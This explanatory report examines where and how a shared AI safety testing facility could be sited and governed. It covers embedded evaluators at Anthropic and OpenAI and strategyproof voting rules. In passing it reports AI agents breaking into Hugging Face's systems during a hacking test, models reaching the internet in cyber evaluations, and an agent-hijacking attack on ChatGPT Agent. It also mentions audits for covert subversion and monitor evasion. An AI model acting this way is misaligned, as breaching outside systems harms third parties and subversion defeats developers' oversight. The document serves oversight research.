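# Choosing the location and governance of a shared AI safety testing facility among competing developers

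## What a shared testing site is and why its location is contested

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, and outsiders increasingly take part in this testing. A shared testing site would bring the outsiders' work together in one facility, physical or remotely accessed, where evaluators test or audit the models of several competing developers. Here, a developer is a company that trains advanced AI models and would submit them for testing. An evaluator is an outside person or body that tests a model or checks a developer's safety claims.

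Auditing is a broader activity than testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an outside check, using non-public information, on whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and its practices meet the relevant standards. The paper observes that developers usually grant access to this information through one-off contracts, and that a developer can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what is published. At a shared site, no developer could set those terms alone. This is much of the idea's appeal, but also why rivals would argue about where the site is and who runs it.

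The closest existing thing to a shared testing site is a small centre in the US Commerce Department, which by May 2026 had agreements to test unreleased models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports Elon Musk's suggestion that competing labs test one another's models, but this would not involve a shared site. A body that only wrote testing standards would not need one either.

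### Three meanings of "location"

Location most plainly means the physical place. Some tests require the evaluator to hold a full copy of the model. For these, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo on a proposed US centre, recommends a core facility with no connection to outside networks. The memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced processors would be enough, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models. A cluster of that size does not have to be built where electricity is cheap, as a training data centre does, so the choice of site is fairly open.

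A site's location also usually determines its legal jurisdiction, meaning whose courts and agencies can give it orders. In November 2026 California's governor released recommendations under which the state would require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, and could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). If those became law, a site in California might be subject to powers that would not apply elsewhere. But a cluster accessed remotely could be in one country while its operator is legally based in another. A developer can also deal with two jurisdictions at once. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* describes Microsoft's agreements with government institutes in the US and the UK.

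The third meaning is a position on a governance scale, which runs from a body that the industry controls to one that a government controls. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been working on something near the industry end. OpenAI confirmed the joint effort in September 2026, as The Straits Times, in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), reported. The plan is for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, on the model of FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. (The copy would sit further towards the industry end than the original, since the US securities regulator supervises FINRA and the labs' plan has no government oversight.)

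A site's position on this scale can change even if its physical location doesn't. For example, former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the US centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). The building and the law had not changed, but a developer on bad terms with the White House would now have reason to feel differently about sending its models there.

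### What each developer stands to gain or lose

A model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would be the most valuable thing a developer brings to the site. Anyone who copies them has the model. The Federation of American Scientists warns that hosting weights for testing creates a risk of theft, and cites a consultancy's view that neither existing data centres nor the AI labs could keep out a determined foreign state. A developer with strong defences takes on a new risk by sending its weights elsewhere, though one with weak defences might find the site safer than its own premises. The US centre told Avcıoğlu (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, xAI to give US early access to AI models*, that developers frequently give it models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so a thief could get a version with fewer protections than the one on sale. A site that held several developers'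 weights at once would presumably attract more attackers than any one developer does.

Exposure to legal orders is a current concern. In autumn 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It sought documents on safety incidents and safeguards and planned to subpoena third-party organisations later, according to the Axios reporting cited in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, a non-profit evaluator. A developer therefore cannot assume that an agency is unable to obtain its test records because another organisation holds them. A single legal demand to a shared site could expose the records of every developer that had used it.

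The choice of site affects who pays for the computing power used in testing. If the host supplies the processors, developers can keep their own for training and for customers. If the site's hardware differs from a developer's own, that developer has to spend engineering time adapting its model, while a rival with matching hardware does not.

Travel and staff time also favour nearby developers. Somebody who knows the model has to help set it up and explain odd results, and at a site without network connections some of that has to happen in person. A trip that takes an afternoon for a developer across the road takes a week for one on another continent. The nearby developer may also find it easier to hire the site's staff, who would know a good deal about how rival models behave and fail. The Federation of American Scientists envisages 80 to 150 technical staff for its centre, a sizeable pool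 of rare skills. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction, which suggests that they take the problem seriously. The effects of travel and nearby hiring are inferences from how the work would have to be done, and there seems to be no documented dispute over either at an AI testing site.

Influence over the site's people and rules is much better documented. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, gave up Anthropic equity and moved across the country to direct the US centre, but was out of the post after four days. White House officials had been concerned about his ties to Anthropic, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Influence is also a concern for the planned industry body. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*,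 a Chinese account by 李, lists possible chief executives, chairs and scientific advisers whom the three companies' working group had discussed. It also reports a worry that the body could become a barrier to entry, above all for developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. Meta was not expected to be in the first round of assessments, yet the standards could later bind it. Fladgate notes that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission has voiced a related suspicion about developers that seek exemptions from competition law to coordinate on safety.

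Rules on publication are part of the same issue. The Associated Press reported that the US centre stopped publishing its research during 2026. Not publishing helps developers whose models did badly and hurts those whose models did well.

### What an outsider can check

Each of these stakes has a part that outsiders can verify and a part that only the developer knows.

| Stake | What an outsider can check | What only the developer knows |
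|---|---|---|
| Security of weights | The site's defences, by inspection and trial attacks | How its own defences compare; what a theft would cost it |
| Legal orders | The law in force and the orders already public | What its files would reveal |
| Computing power | The number and type of processors at the site | Its spare capacity; the effort of adapting its model |
| Travel and staff time | Distances and the length of a test | What its engineers would otherwise be doing |
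| Hiring | Which rivals have offices nearby | Which of its people a rival could tempt away |
| Influence | Written rules, past employers, financial ties | Which findings it expects and would rather keep quiet |

The split matters because a developer can safely misreport only what nobody else can check. If it overstates the travel time to a site, a rival can look up the flights. But if it says that a government host is intolerable because of the commercial damage a leak would do, nobody outside the company can check the size of that damage, so the developer can safely exaggerate it. The developer's overall preference is also private, because it depends on both kinds of fact and on the private weight the developer gives each. Verification can therefore reduce exaggeration but cannot eliminate it.

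Developers' actions are limited evidence of what they prefer. According to the reporting that Stan summarises, the three companies behind the planned standards body first wanted federal oversight, and turned to a body of their own after a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. An outsider cannot tell from this whether the companies' preferences changed or only their options did.

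### Five developers on one scale

Suppose that five developers, A to E, must agree where a shared site should sit on a governance scale from 0 (the industry runs it alone) to 10 (a government runs it alone). Each has an ideal point, the position it prefers most. A's is 1, B's is 2, C's is 3, D's is 7 and E's is 9. Governance suits this example better than the other two meanings of location because places lie on a two-dimensional map and jurisdictions have no natural order.

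The developers have single-peaked preferences if each has one ideal point and likes positions less the further they lie from it in either direction. For example, D, whose ideal point is 7, prefers 6 to 5 and 8 to 9. Single-peakedness alone does not determine whether D prefers 5 or 8, because they lie on opposite sides of its peak. Most of the literature adds a stronger assumption, that a participant's dissatisfaction equals the distance from its ideal point to the site. Under that assumption, D prefers 8 (distance 1) to 5 (distance 2). Real developers might violate even the weaker assumption. A developer that could accept a purely private body or a full government regulator, but dreaded a hybrid in which nobody was clearly responsible, would have two peaks.

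Two standard measures of how well a site serves the group treat distance as the cost. If the site is at *y* and participant *i* has ideal point *x*ᵢ, that participant's distance is |*y* − *x*ᵢ|. Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems*, define the social cost as the sum of these distances and the maximum cost as the largest of them.

| Site at | A | B | C | D | E | Social cost | Maximum cost |
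|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 13 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 15 | 4 |
| 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 17 | 6 |

No position has a social cost below 13 or a maximum cost below 4, and the two measures favour different sites. Choosing between them requires a judgement about fairness. Both measures also count a unit of distance equally for every developer and leave out everyone who is not a developer. Leaving these people out is a serious omission, given that Brundage and colleagues regard outsiders such as users and insurers as the people AI systems affect most.

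All of this assumes that the ideal points are known, and in practice whoever chooses the site has only the developers' reports. A rule is strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. In symbols, let *f* be the rule that turns reports into a site. For every participant *i*, every set of reports by the others and every false report *x*ᵢ′, strategyproofness requires

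|*f*(*x*ᵢ, others) − *x*ᵢ| ≤ |*f*(*x*ᵢ′, others) − *x*ᵢ|.

The left side is the participant's cost when it tells the truth, and the right side is its true cost when it lies.

Taking the average of the reports fails this test. Honest reports give 22/5 = 4.4, which is 4.6 away from E's ideal point of 9. If E reports 10 instead, the average rises to 4.6 and E is 0.2 better off. A can respond by reporting 0, which moves the site back to 4.4, but two of the five reports are then false, and anyone who reads them will think the developers are further apart than they are. The best-known strategyproof rule for this setting is the median rule, which picks the middle reported ideal point.

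### A theory built for other facilities

This theory concerns public facilities in general, and none of it was developed with AI in mind. *Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (2025) gives parks, transit stations and clinics as examples, and the survey by Chan and colleagues extends the idea to choosing a classroom's temperature or a political committee. Walsh (2025), in *Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location*, looks for strategyproof rules that leave participants as equally satisfied as possible, and suggests fair division and advertising auctions as further uses.

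Short searches of preprints and of the news in late 2026 found no paper that models the siting of an AI testing facility, though one may exist. The two closest papers deal with other parts of the problem and include no choice of site. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates what happens when evaluators depend for revenue on the companies they assess. Its results were unstable. Concentration rose slightly when the simulated participants followed simple programmed rules, a difference that chance could easily explain, and fell when language models controlled them, in a sample of two. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) sets up a game among developers, regulators, users and commentators who can pay to investigate whether a system is safe.

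Applying the borrowed theory therefore requires some care. In the basic model, a participant cares only about its own distance from the facility, whereas a developer may also care how close the site is to a rival. Chan and colleagues list work in which participants affect one another, but as a variant. The basic model also assumes a fixed set of participants who all use the facility wherever it is placed. AI developers can limit outside evaluators' access or stop working with them, as the Associated Press points out, so a developer that dislikes the chosen site may stay away.

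## Where leading developers are tested today and who sets the terms

In late 2026 the deepest outside testing of leading AI models took place in the developers' own offices, on terms that each developer agreed separately with each evaluator. Until then outsiders had mostly worked remotely. OpenAI had let outside organisations test early versions of its models, using their own methods, since GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), the company wrote that the US and UK government institutes and private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research had received early versions of its o3 model. It reported their findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents that accompany a release. Outside teams working this way can test a model but see little of the company that developed it.

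In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in an essay published on the 12th to let independent observers work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised similar access. Outside evaluators who work inside one developer's premises and systems are called embedded evaluators.

### Accenture and METR at Anthropic

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator within a week. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) names Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as the lead. Faculty is to test models and their safeguards with access comparable to an employee's, including watching models in training and speaking directly to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Many details were still open, and Anthropic acknowledged that no standards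 existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is more concrete. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story published by CNA. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models (how the networks are built). METR does not seem to be limited to a set list of interviewees. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

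The evaluators are funded in different ways. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it thinks pooled or government funds should take over in the long term. It also reports that Anthropic discussed METR's role on the basis that METR would use its own funds. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but companies have given it model access and tokens, the units in which they meter use. It can afford this policy because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

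METR can publish its conclusions about risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories fixed in advance and, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), it decides whether a passage falls into one of those categories. METR cannot overrule that decision, but it may object in public without revealing the withheld text.

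A METR report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research illustrates what redaction can remove. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's admission that the published version lacks some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk, and notes that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore could not check METR's reasoning on whether the acceleration would continue.

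METR's terms are also the best that Anthropic offers. The company is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly. METR is in the third, which offers similar publication rights and access like an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

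These terms came out of a dispute. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. Another said the difficulty is that a company's most valuable secrets can also be evidence about risk. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about computing power and training among the things it cannot share publicly, and an evaluator who wanted to know how fast Anthropic's models were improving would presumably ask for that information. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had published its own proposal, which asked developers for private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about access limits and redactions.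 NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports METR's promise that its report would describe the limits on its own work.

Two of the restrictions exist because evaluators also deal with rivals. Anthropic withholds its architecture because it fears leaks from evaluators who may also work for other companies, although Clubic reports that it generally tries to share the architecture, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The embedded team's work is also closed to the rest of METR, including researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* explains that the Accenture deal is non-exclusive and that Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers. The deal is therefore likely to raise the same problem.

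If Anthropic is this careful with six people in its own offices, it would probably withhold more from a shared site that also tested its rivals' models. Separating teams also makes it harder to compare developers, which would be one of the main benefits of a shared site.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI first had outside investigators on its premises in the summer of 2026 because of an emergency. In July, a large group of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Two METR employees and a researcher from another AI safety non-profit investigated, and METR published the results on 26 August.

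The three researchers at first had two days on site. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones, or at most 18 person-days. There was far too much material to read in that time, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they rated as significantly worse than human researchers in judgement and reliability. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. He also said that the field lacked good ways to understand what AI systems are doing and aiming at when many of them work together.

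More days on site would have eased the first problem but probably not the second. A shared site with permanent staff might do better on both, since the staff could develop methods between incidents instead of improvising during one. But they would still need the logs, which in this case belonged to the company under investigation. That company also decided how many times the investigators could come back.

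### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations for a first phase of embedded assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) and will separately test the company's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some of what it learns.

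Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's task looks like contract work for OpenAI. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator is in an odd position when the company it evaluates has recently tried to buy it, even if the refusal counts in its favour.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed of the four. Its team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, or roughly 500 person-days if all work full time, and will publish two reports. The team will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion (working covertly against the developer), that strong tests do not bring subversion out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

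| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams, minus listed exceptions | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Grounds for withholding | Customer data, legal privilege, model architecture | Technical infeasibility, security risks, intellectual property |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI approves staff in advance; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
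| Redactions | Anthropic can require them within categories fixed in advance; METR may object publicly | OpenAI may request them for confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain their effect |

The redaction terms are fairly similar, but the default access differs more. METR's team at Anthropic can see what a colleague would see unless it is on a list of exceptions, whereas Apollo's team at OpenAI sees what OpenAI has selected.

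OpenAI's terms also restrict how Apollo can use conversations with employees. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Refusing therefore has a downside for OpenAI, but an employee's account could stay unpublished if there is no other evidence for it.

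METR works at both companies, which allows a cleaner comparison than the table does. At OpenAI it can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only for one training run and within the access agreed for it. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was narrower than METR had proposed in October. The other developer gave METR broad access, so METR's reputation or competence cannot explain OpenAI's narrower terms.

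In September, Altman pledged that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators during the Hugging Face inquiry, called the September pledge an overpromise that the company wanted to quietly walk back. By then, OpenAI had fired Korbak and two other employees who worked on safety. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports these criticisms and OpenAI's reply that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI added that assessors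 can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting official statements about things they have learned informally.

The critics have the stronger argument about the wording of the pledge, since employees do not normally need permission to talk to one another. The lack of standards might explain a cautious start, but Anthropic had no standards to follow a month earlier either, and it gave METR much more access. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. He still welcomes the programme, calls the partners credible, and hopes that it will lead to fuller access.

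### Why the terms are weak evidence of preferences

Mowshowitz also writes that no one was forcing OpenAI to do any of this, but according to ITPro, political pressure was. Anyone inferring OpenAI's preferences from the November terms has to settle that disagreement first, because a concession made under pressure is weaker evidence of what a company wants than one offered freely.

The terms are the outcome of bargaining, and they reflect the developer's legal situation, the evaluator's alternatives and timing as well as the developer's preferences. California sued OpenAI in the same week as the announcement, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents as evidence of a "loss of control". A company in that position has an obvious reason to supervise what its employees tell outsiders, even if it doesn't object to audits in general. METR has its own funding and can refuse an offer it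 dislikes, while a smaller organisation may accept a publication veto to get access. Anthropic's position on publication apparently softened within a few weeks in the autumn, and its underlying view of outside scrutiny seems unlikely to have changed that quickly.

More basically, neither company was choosing between sites, so these contracts are weak evidence of where Anthropic and OpenAI fall on the governance scale from 0 to 10. Anthropic may have been generous to METR because it would welcome scrutiny anywhere, in which case a strong outside host might suit it well. It could equally be hoping that good in-house access will head off demands for a government-run site. Both motives would produce the same contract, but they put the company's ideal point at different ends of the scale.

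Public statements address the question more directly, but companies can make them without committing to anything. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but cautioned that a handful of entities should not control oversight. His caution may reflect a sincere view about governance, or it may reflect Microsoft's interests if the company expects to be left out of that group.

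### Government institutes that several developers use

The US centre described earlier, now called CAISSI, was previously the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute. At each institution, the same staff can apply the same methods to competing developers' models.

Developers' agreements with the institutes are voluntary. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes what one of them involved. The US centre received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user, and used it to learn how the system was built. Its team later attacked the released version and found two new vulnerabilities. The team at first thought OpenAI's other defences made these useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent itself. The full attack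 worked about half the time and could have let an attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on other websites.

The episode supports pooling expertise, since the attack required people who knew conventional computer security as well as people who knew AI agents. It also shows that some kinds of testing need little more than a group of people with accounts, and that little has to be moved to a shared site. The centre was attacking a product already on sale, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the weights left the company.

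OpenAI has worked with the UK institute on safeguards against biological misuse and on cyber-range evaluations, which let a model operate freely on a practice computer network. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during cyber evaluations run by outside testers, with safeguards reduced for the tests. One of these incidents occurred while the UK institute was running a cyber range with internet access. The incidents were separate from the Hugging Face breach. ITPro has also traced incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to "misconfigurations" at a single testing firm, Irregular.

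In that last case, three rivals used one supplier and all three had incidents. A shared site would concentrate this risk further, although it would also leave only one set-up to fix. The Federation of American Scientists recommends a core facility with no outside connections, which should prevent this particular failure. Theft is a separate risk, and attackers already target evaluators. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later methodically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

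The institutes are only loosely shared sites. Competing developers share the evaluators and, to some extent, the equipment, but each has its own agreement and can presumably let it lapse. No developer has had to accept a location or rules that its competitors chose.

### Testing by rivals and by one evaluator for several rivals

Developers have also tested each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results in separate posts on 27 August. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini reasoning models at least as well aligned as its own, but saw concerning behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI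 found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models followed the order of priority among instructions well but were weaker at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training.

The two companies used no shared site and no third party. Each tested its rival's models in-house, chose its own tests and wrote up the results. Neither had to reveal an unreleased model. GPT-5, for example, was not available during the testing. The companies would probably be less willing to give each other this kind of access to unreleased models.

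METR came closer to a joint audit in early 2026, without a shared facility. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers several developers in one exercise. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning text, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each participant. The participants then approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR designed the exercise to assess companies rather than individual models, and to run periodically so that its timing doesn't depend on any single product release.

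This shared evaluator provides part of what a shared site would. Its weak point is the approval step. If a fact about one developer means little without the matching fact about the others, the most secretive participant can limit what the report includes about all of them.

### What would have to leave the building

Only some of this work could move to a shared site fairly easily. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare, which is a reason to put the testing in one place. She also said that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, and that testing a model alone can miss the effect of its harness, the software that turns it into an agent. A better harness can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so a developer that sent only its weights to the site might get a result that did not describe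 its product.

Access to a model's weights and to comprehensive background information probably allows the most accurate risk assessments. For its own experiments on unreleased models, METR says evaluators would ideally also have about the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

Apollo's four claims illustrate what a shared site might be able to test and what might require evidence from inside the developer. A site with a copy of the model and its harness could test whether strong evaluations bring out subversion. If it also had the developer's monitoring tools, it could probably begin to test whether the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. But the evidence on whether training rewarded subversion, and whether models have attempted it during internal use, is in the company's training data, logs and staff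 memories. A developer could copy the records to the site or let evaluators read them remotely, but it would choose which records to share.

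## When truthful reporting is the best strategy in a vote on one site

None of the testing arrangements in use by late 2026 made rival developers agree on a single site. Suppose developers A to E had to agree on one by reporting their ideal points on the governance scale, which are 1, 2, 3, 7 and 9. Whether truthful reporting is their best strategy depends on the rule that turns the reports into a site.

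### Why averaging rewards exaggeration

Under the average rule, a developer that changes its report by 5 points moves the site by 1. E could gain 0.2 by exaggerating, and D can gain more. If D reports 10 instead of its ideal point of 7, the site moves from the honest average of 4.4 to 5.0, and its distance from D's ideal point falls from 2.6 to 2.0.

The other developers have the same incentive. Anyone whose ideal point is below the current average gains by reporting a lower number, and anyone above it gains by reporting a higher one, until they reach the end of the scale or the average reaches their ideal point. In this example they all reach the end of the scale, with A, B and C reporting 0 and D and E reporting 10, so the site is at 20/5 = 4.0. C comes closest to stopping early, but even when C reports 0, the site is still above C's ideal point of 3. No other set of reports is stable.

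The site has moved by only 0.4, but D and E are now further from it than if everyone had been honest. Neither can fix this alone, since the site would fall to 3.4 if D went back to reporting 7. Organisers who choose the average also presumably want the site to reflect how strongly the developers differ, but from reports of 0 and 10 they can learn only which side of the site each developer is on.

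### Why nobody gains by lying under the median rule

The median of the five honest reports is 3, and no developer can improve on this by reporting a different number. If the other four reports are fixed, the fifth developer can only move the median within the range between the middle two of those four. If it reports a number in that range, its number becomes the median. If it reports something lower, the median is the lower of the two, and if it reports something higher, the median is the higher.

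| Developer | Ideal point | The other four reports | Range it can reach | Best point in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2, 3, 7, 9 | 3 to 7 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1, 3, 7, 9 | 3 to 7 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 1, 2, 7, 9 | 2 to 7 | 3 |
| D | 7 | 1, 2, 3, 9 | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| E | 9 | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 2 to 3 | 3 |

An honest report always produces the point in the range nearest the developer's ideal point, which is the best point it could get if its preferences are single-peaked. The argument doesn't depend on how dissatisfied anyone is or whether the other four reports are true. Weymark (2011) states the key step as a lemma in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*: on any interval, the best point under a single-peaked preference is the median of the two endpoints and the peak.

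The median also minimises the total distance between the developers and the site. Any move away from 3 takes the site further from at least three of the five developers. Moving it up, for example, takes it away from A, B and C and towards only D and E. For the same reason, 3 would beat any other position in a straight majority vote, a result that Weymark traces to the economist Duncan Black in 1948. With an even number of developers there are two middle reports, and the organisers have to fix in advance which one counts.

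Truthful reporting is safe under this rule, but a false report often leads to the same site. E gets a site at 3 whether it reports 9, 5 or 3, so its report is good evidence of what it wants only if E understands the rule and chooses to be truthful.

The proof also assumes that each developer reports once. Suppose E registers two subsidiaries as separate participants, both with an ideal point of 9. The reports become 1, 2, 3, 7, 9, 9 and 9, the median rises to 7, and E's distance falls from 6 to 2. Yan and Chen (2020), in *Strategyproof Facility Location Mechanisms with Richer Action Spaces*, study a version of this problem in which participants have several locations each and may hide some or list others twice. If the organisers cannot tell which reports belong to the same participant, only a rule that ignores the reports is strategyproof. If they can tell, they can replace each participant's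 locations with their median and then take the median of those medians. The organisers of a shared site would therefore need a rule on corporate ownership before holding a vote.

### Phantom votes and a public default

The plain median gives three developers out of five complete control. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, found the other rules that are equally safe from lying. He considered rules that use only the reported ideal points and added two requirements. The rule must be anonymous, meaning that it does not matter who sent which report. It must also be efficient, meaning that it never picks a site when another would suit someone better and nobody worse. For *n* participants with single-peaked preferences, every strategyproof rule of this kind has the form

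*f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = median(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, *α*₁, …, *α*ₙ₋₁),

where the *α*s are fixed numbers written into the rule in advance. They work like the votes of participants who don't exist, and the literature calls them phantom votes. Every choice of these numbers gives a strategyproof rule, because the earlier argument never asked whether the other reports came from real developers.

The efficiency requirement limits the number of phantoms to *n* − 1. Five developers who all want 8 outnumber four phantoms, so they get 8. With six phantoms at 5, the site would stay at 5 even if every developer wanted it elsewhere. That rule ignores every report, but it is strategyproof and anonymous, and Moulin's theorem allows it when efficiency is not required.

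Phantoms can even reproduce the result that the average rule gives when developers exaggerate. With four phantoms at 2, 4, 6 and 8, honest reports give the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, whose median is 4. The average was also 4 after everyone had exaggerated. Organisers who prefer the average could adopt this rule and get the same site from honest reports.

Putting all four phantoms at 5 might be more useful for a testing site. The list is then 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 5, 5, 7, 9, and the site moves from 3 to 5. The phantoms act as a public default, which gives some weight to users and other outsiders who are not counted in the developers' distances. The site leaves 5 only if all five developers want to move it in the same direction, and then it goes only as far as the most reluctant of them wants. Using fewer phantoms lowers the majority needed to move the site, to four developers with two phantoms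 at 5 and to three with none.

Someone still has to choose the default, so the bargaining continues. A, B and C all lose when the site moves from 3 to 5, and if they already know their ideal points, they will argue for lower phantoms. A strategyproof rule gives developers no reason to misreport their ideal points, but they can still try to influence which rule is chosen. A legislature or a funder could fix the phantoms before it knew who the participants would be, but in an industry with a handful of leading developers, it could probably guess who they would be.

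Organisers willing to drop anonymity have more options. Weymark sets out Moulin's general family of rules, which has one parameter for every subset of participants, or 32 for five developers. The family includes dictatorship, as well as rules that count one developer's report twice, perhaps because that developer trains more models.

Some positions may also be impossible. Suppose the law allowed a private body or a public agency but nothing strictly between 4 and 6. *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness* (Massó and Moreno de Barreda, 2010) shows that when dissatisfaction depends only on how far the outcome is from a voter's preferred position, some strategyproof rules have jumps, which can skip infeasible positions. For example, the organisers could take the plain median and, if it fell in the gap, move it to the nearer edge. Under this rule, a developer might have a reason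 to lie if it minded outcomes on one side of its preferred position more than equally distant ones on the other.

### The cost to the worst-placed developer

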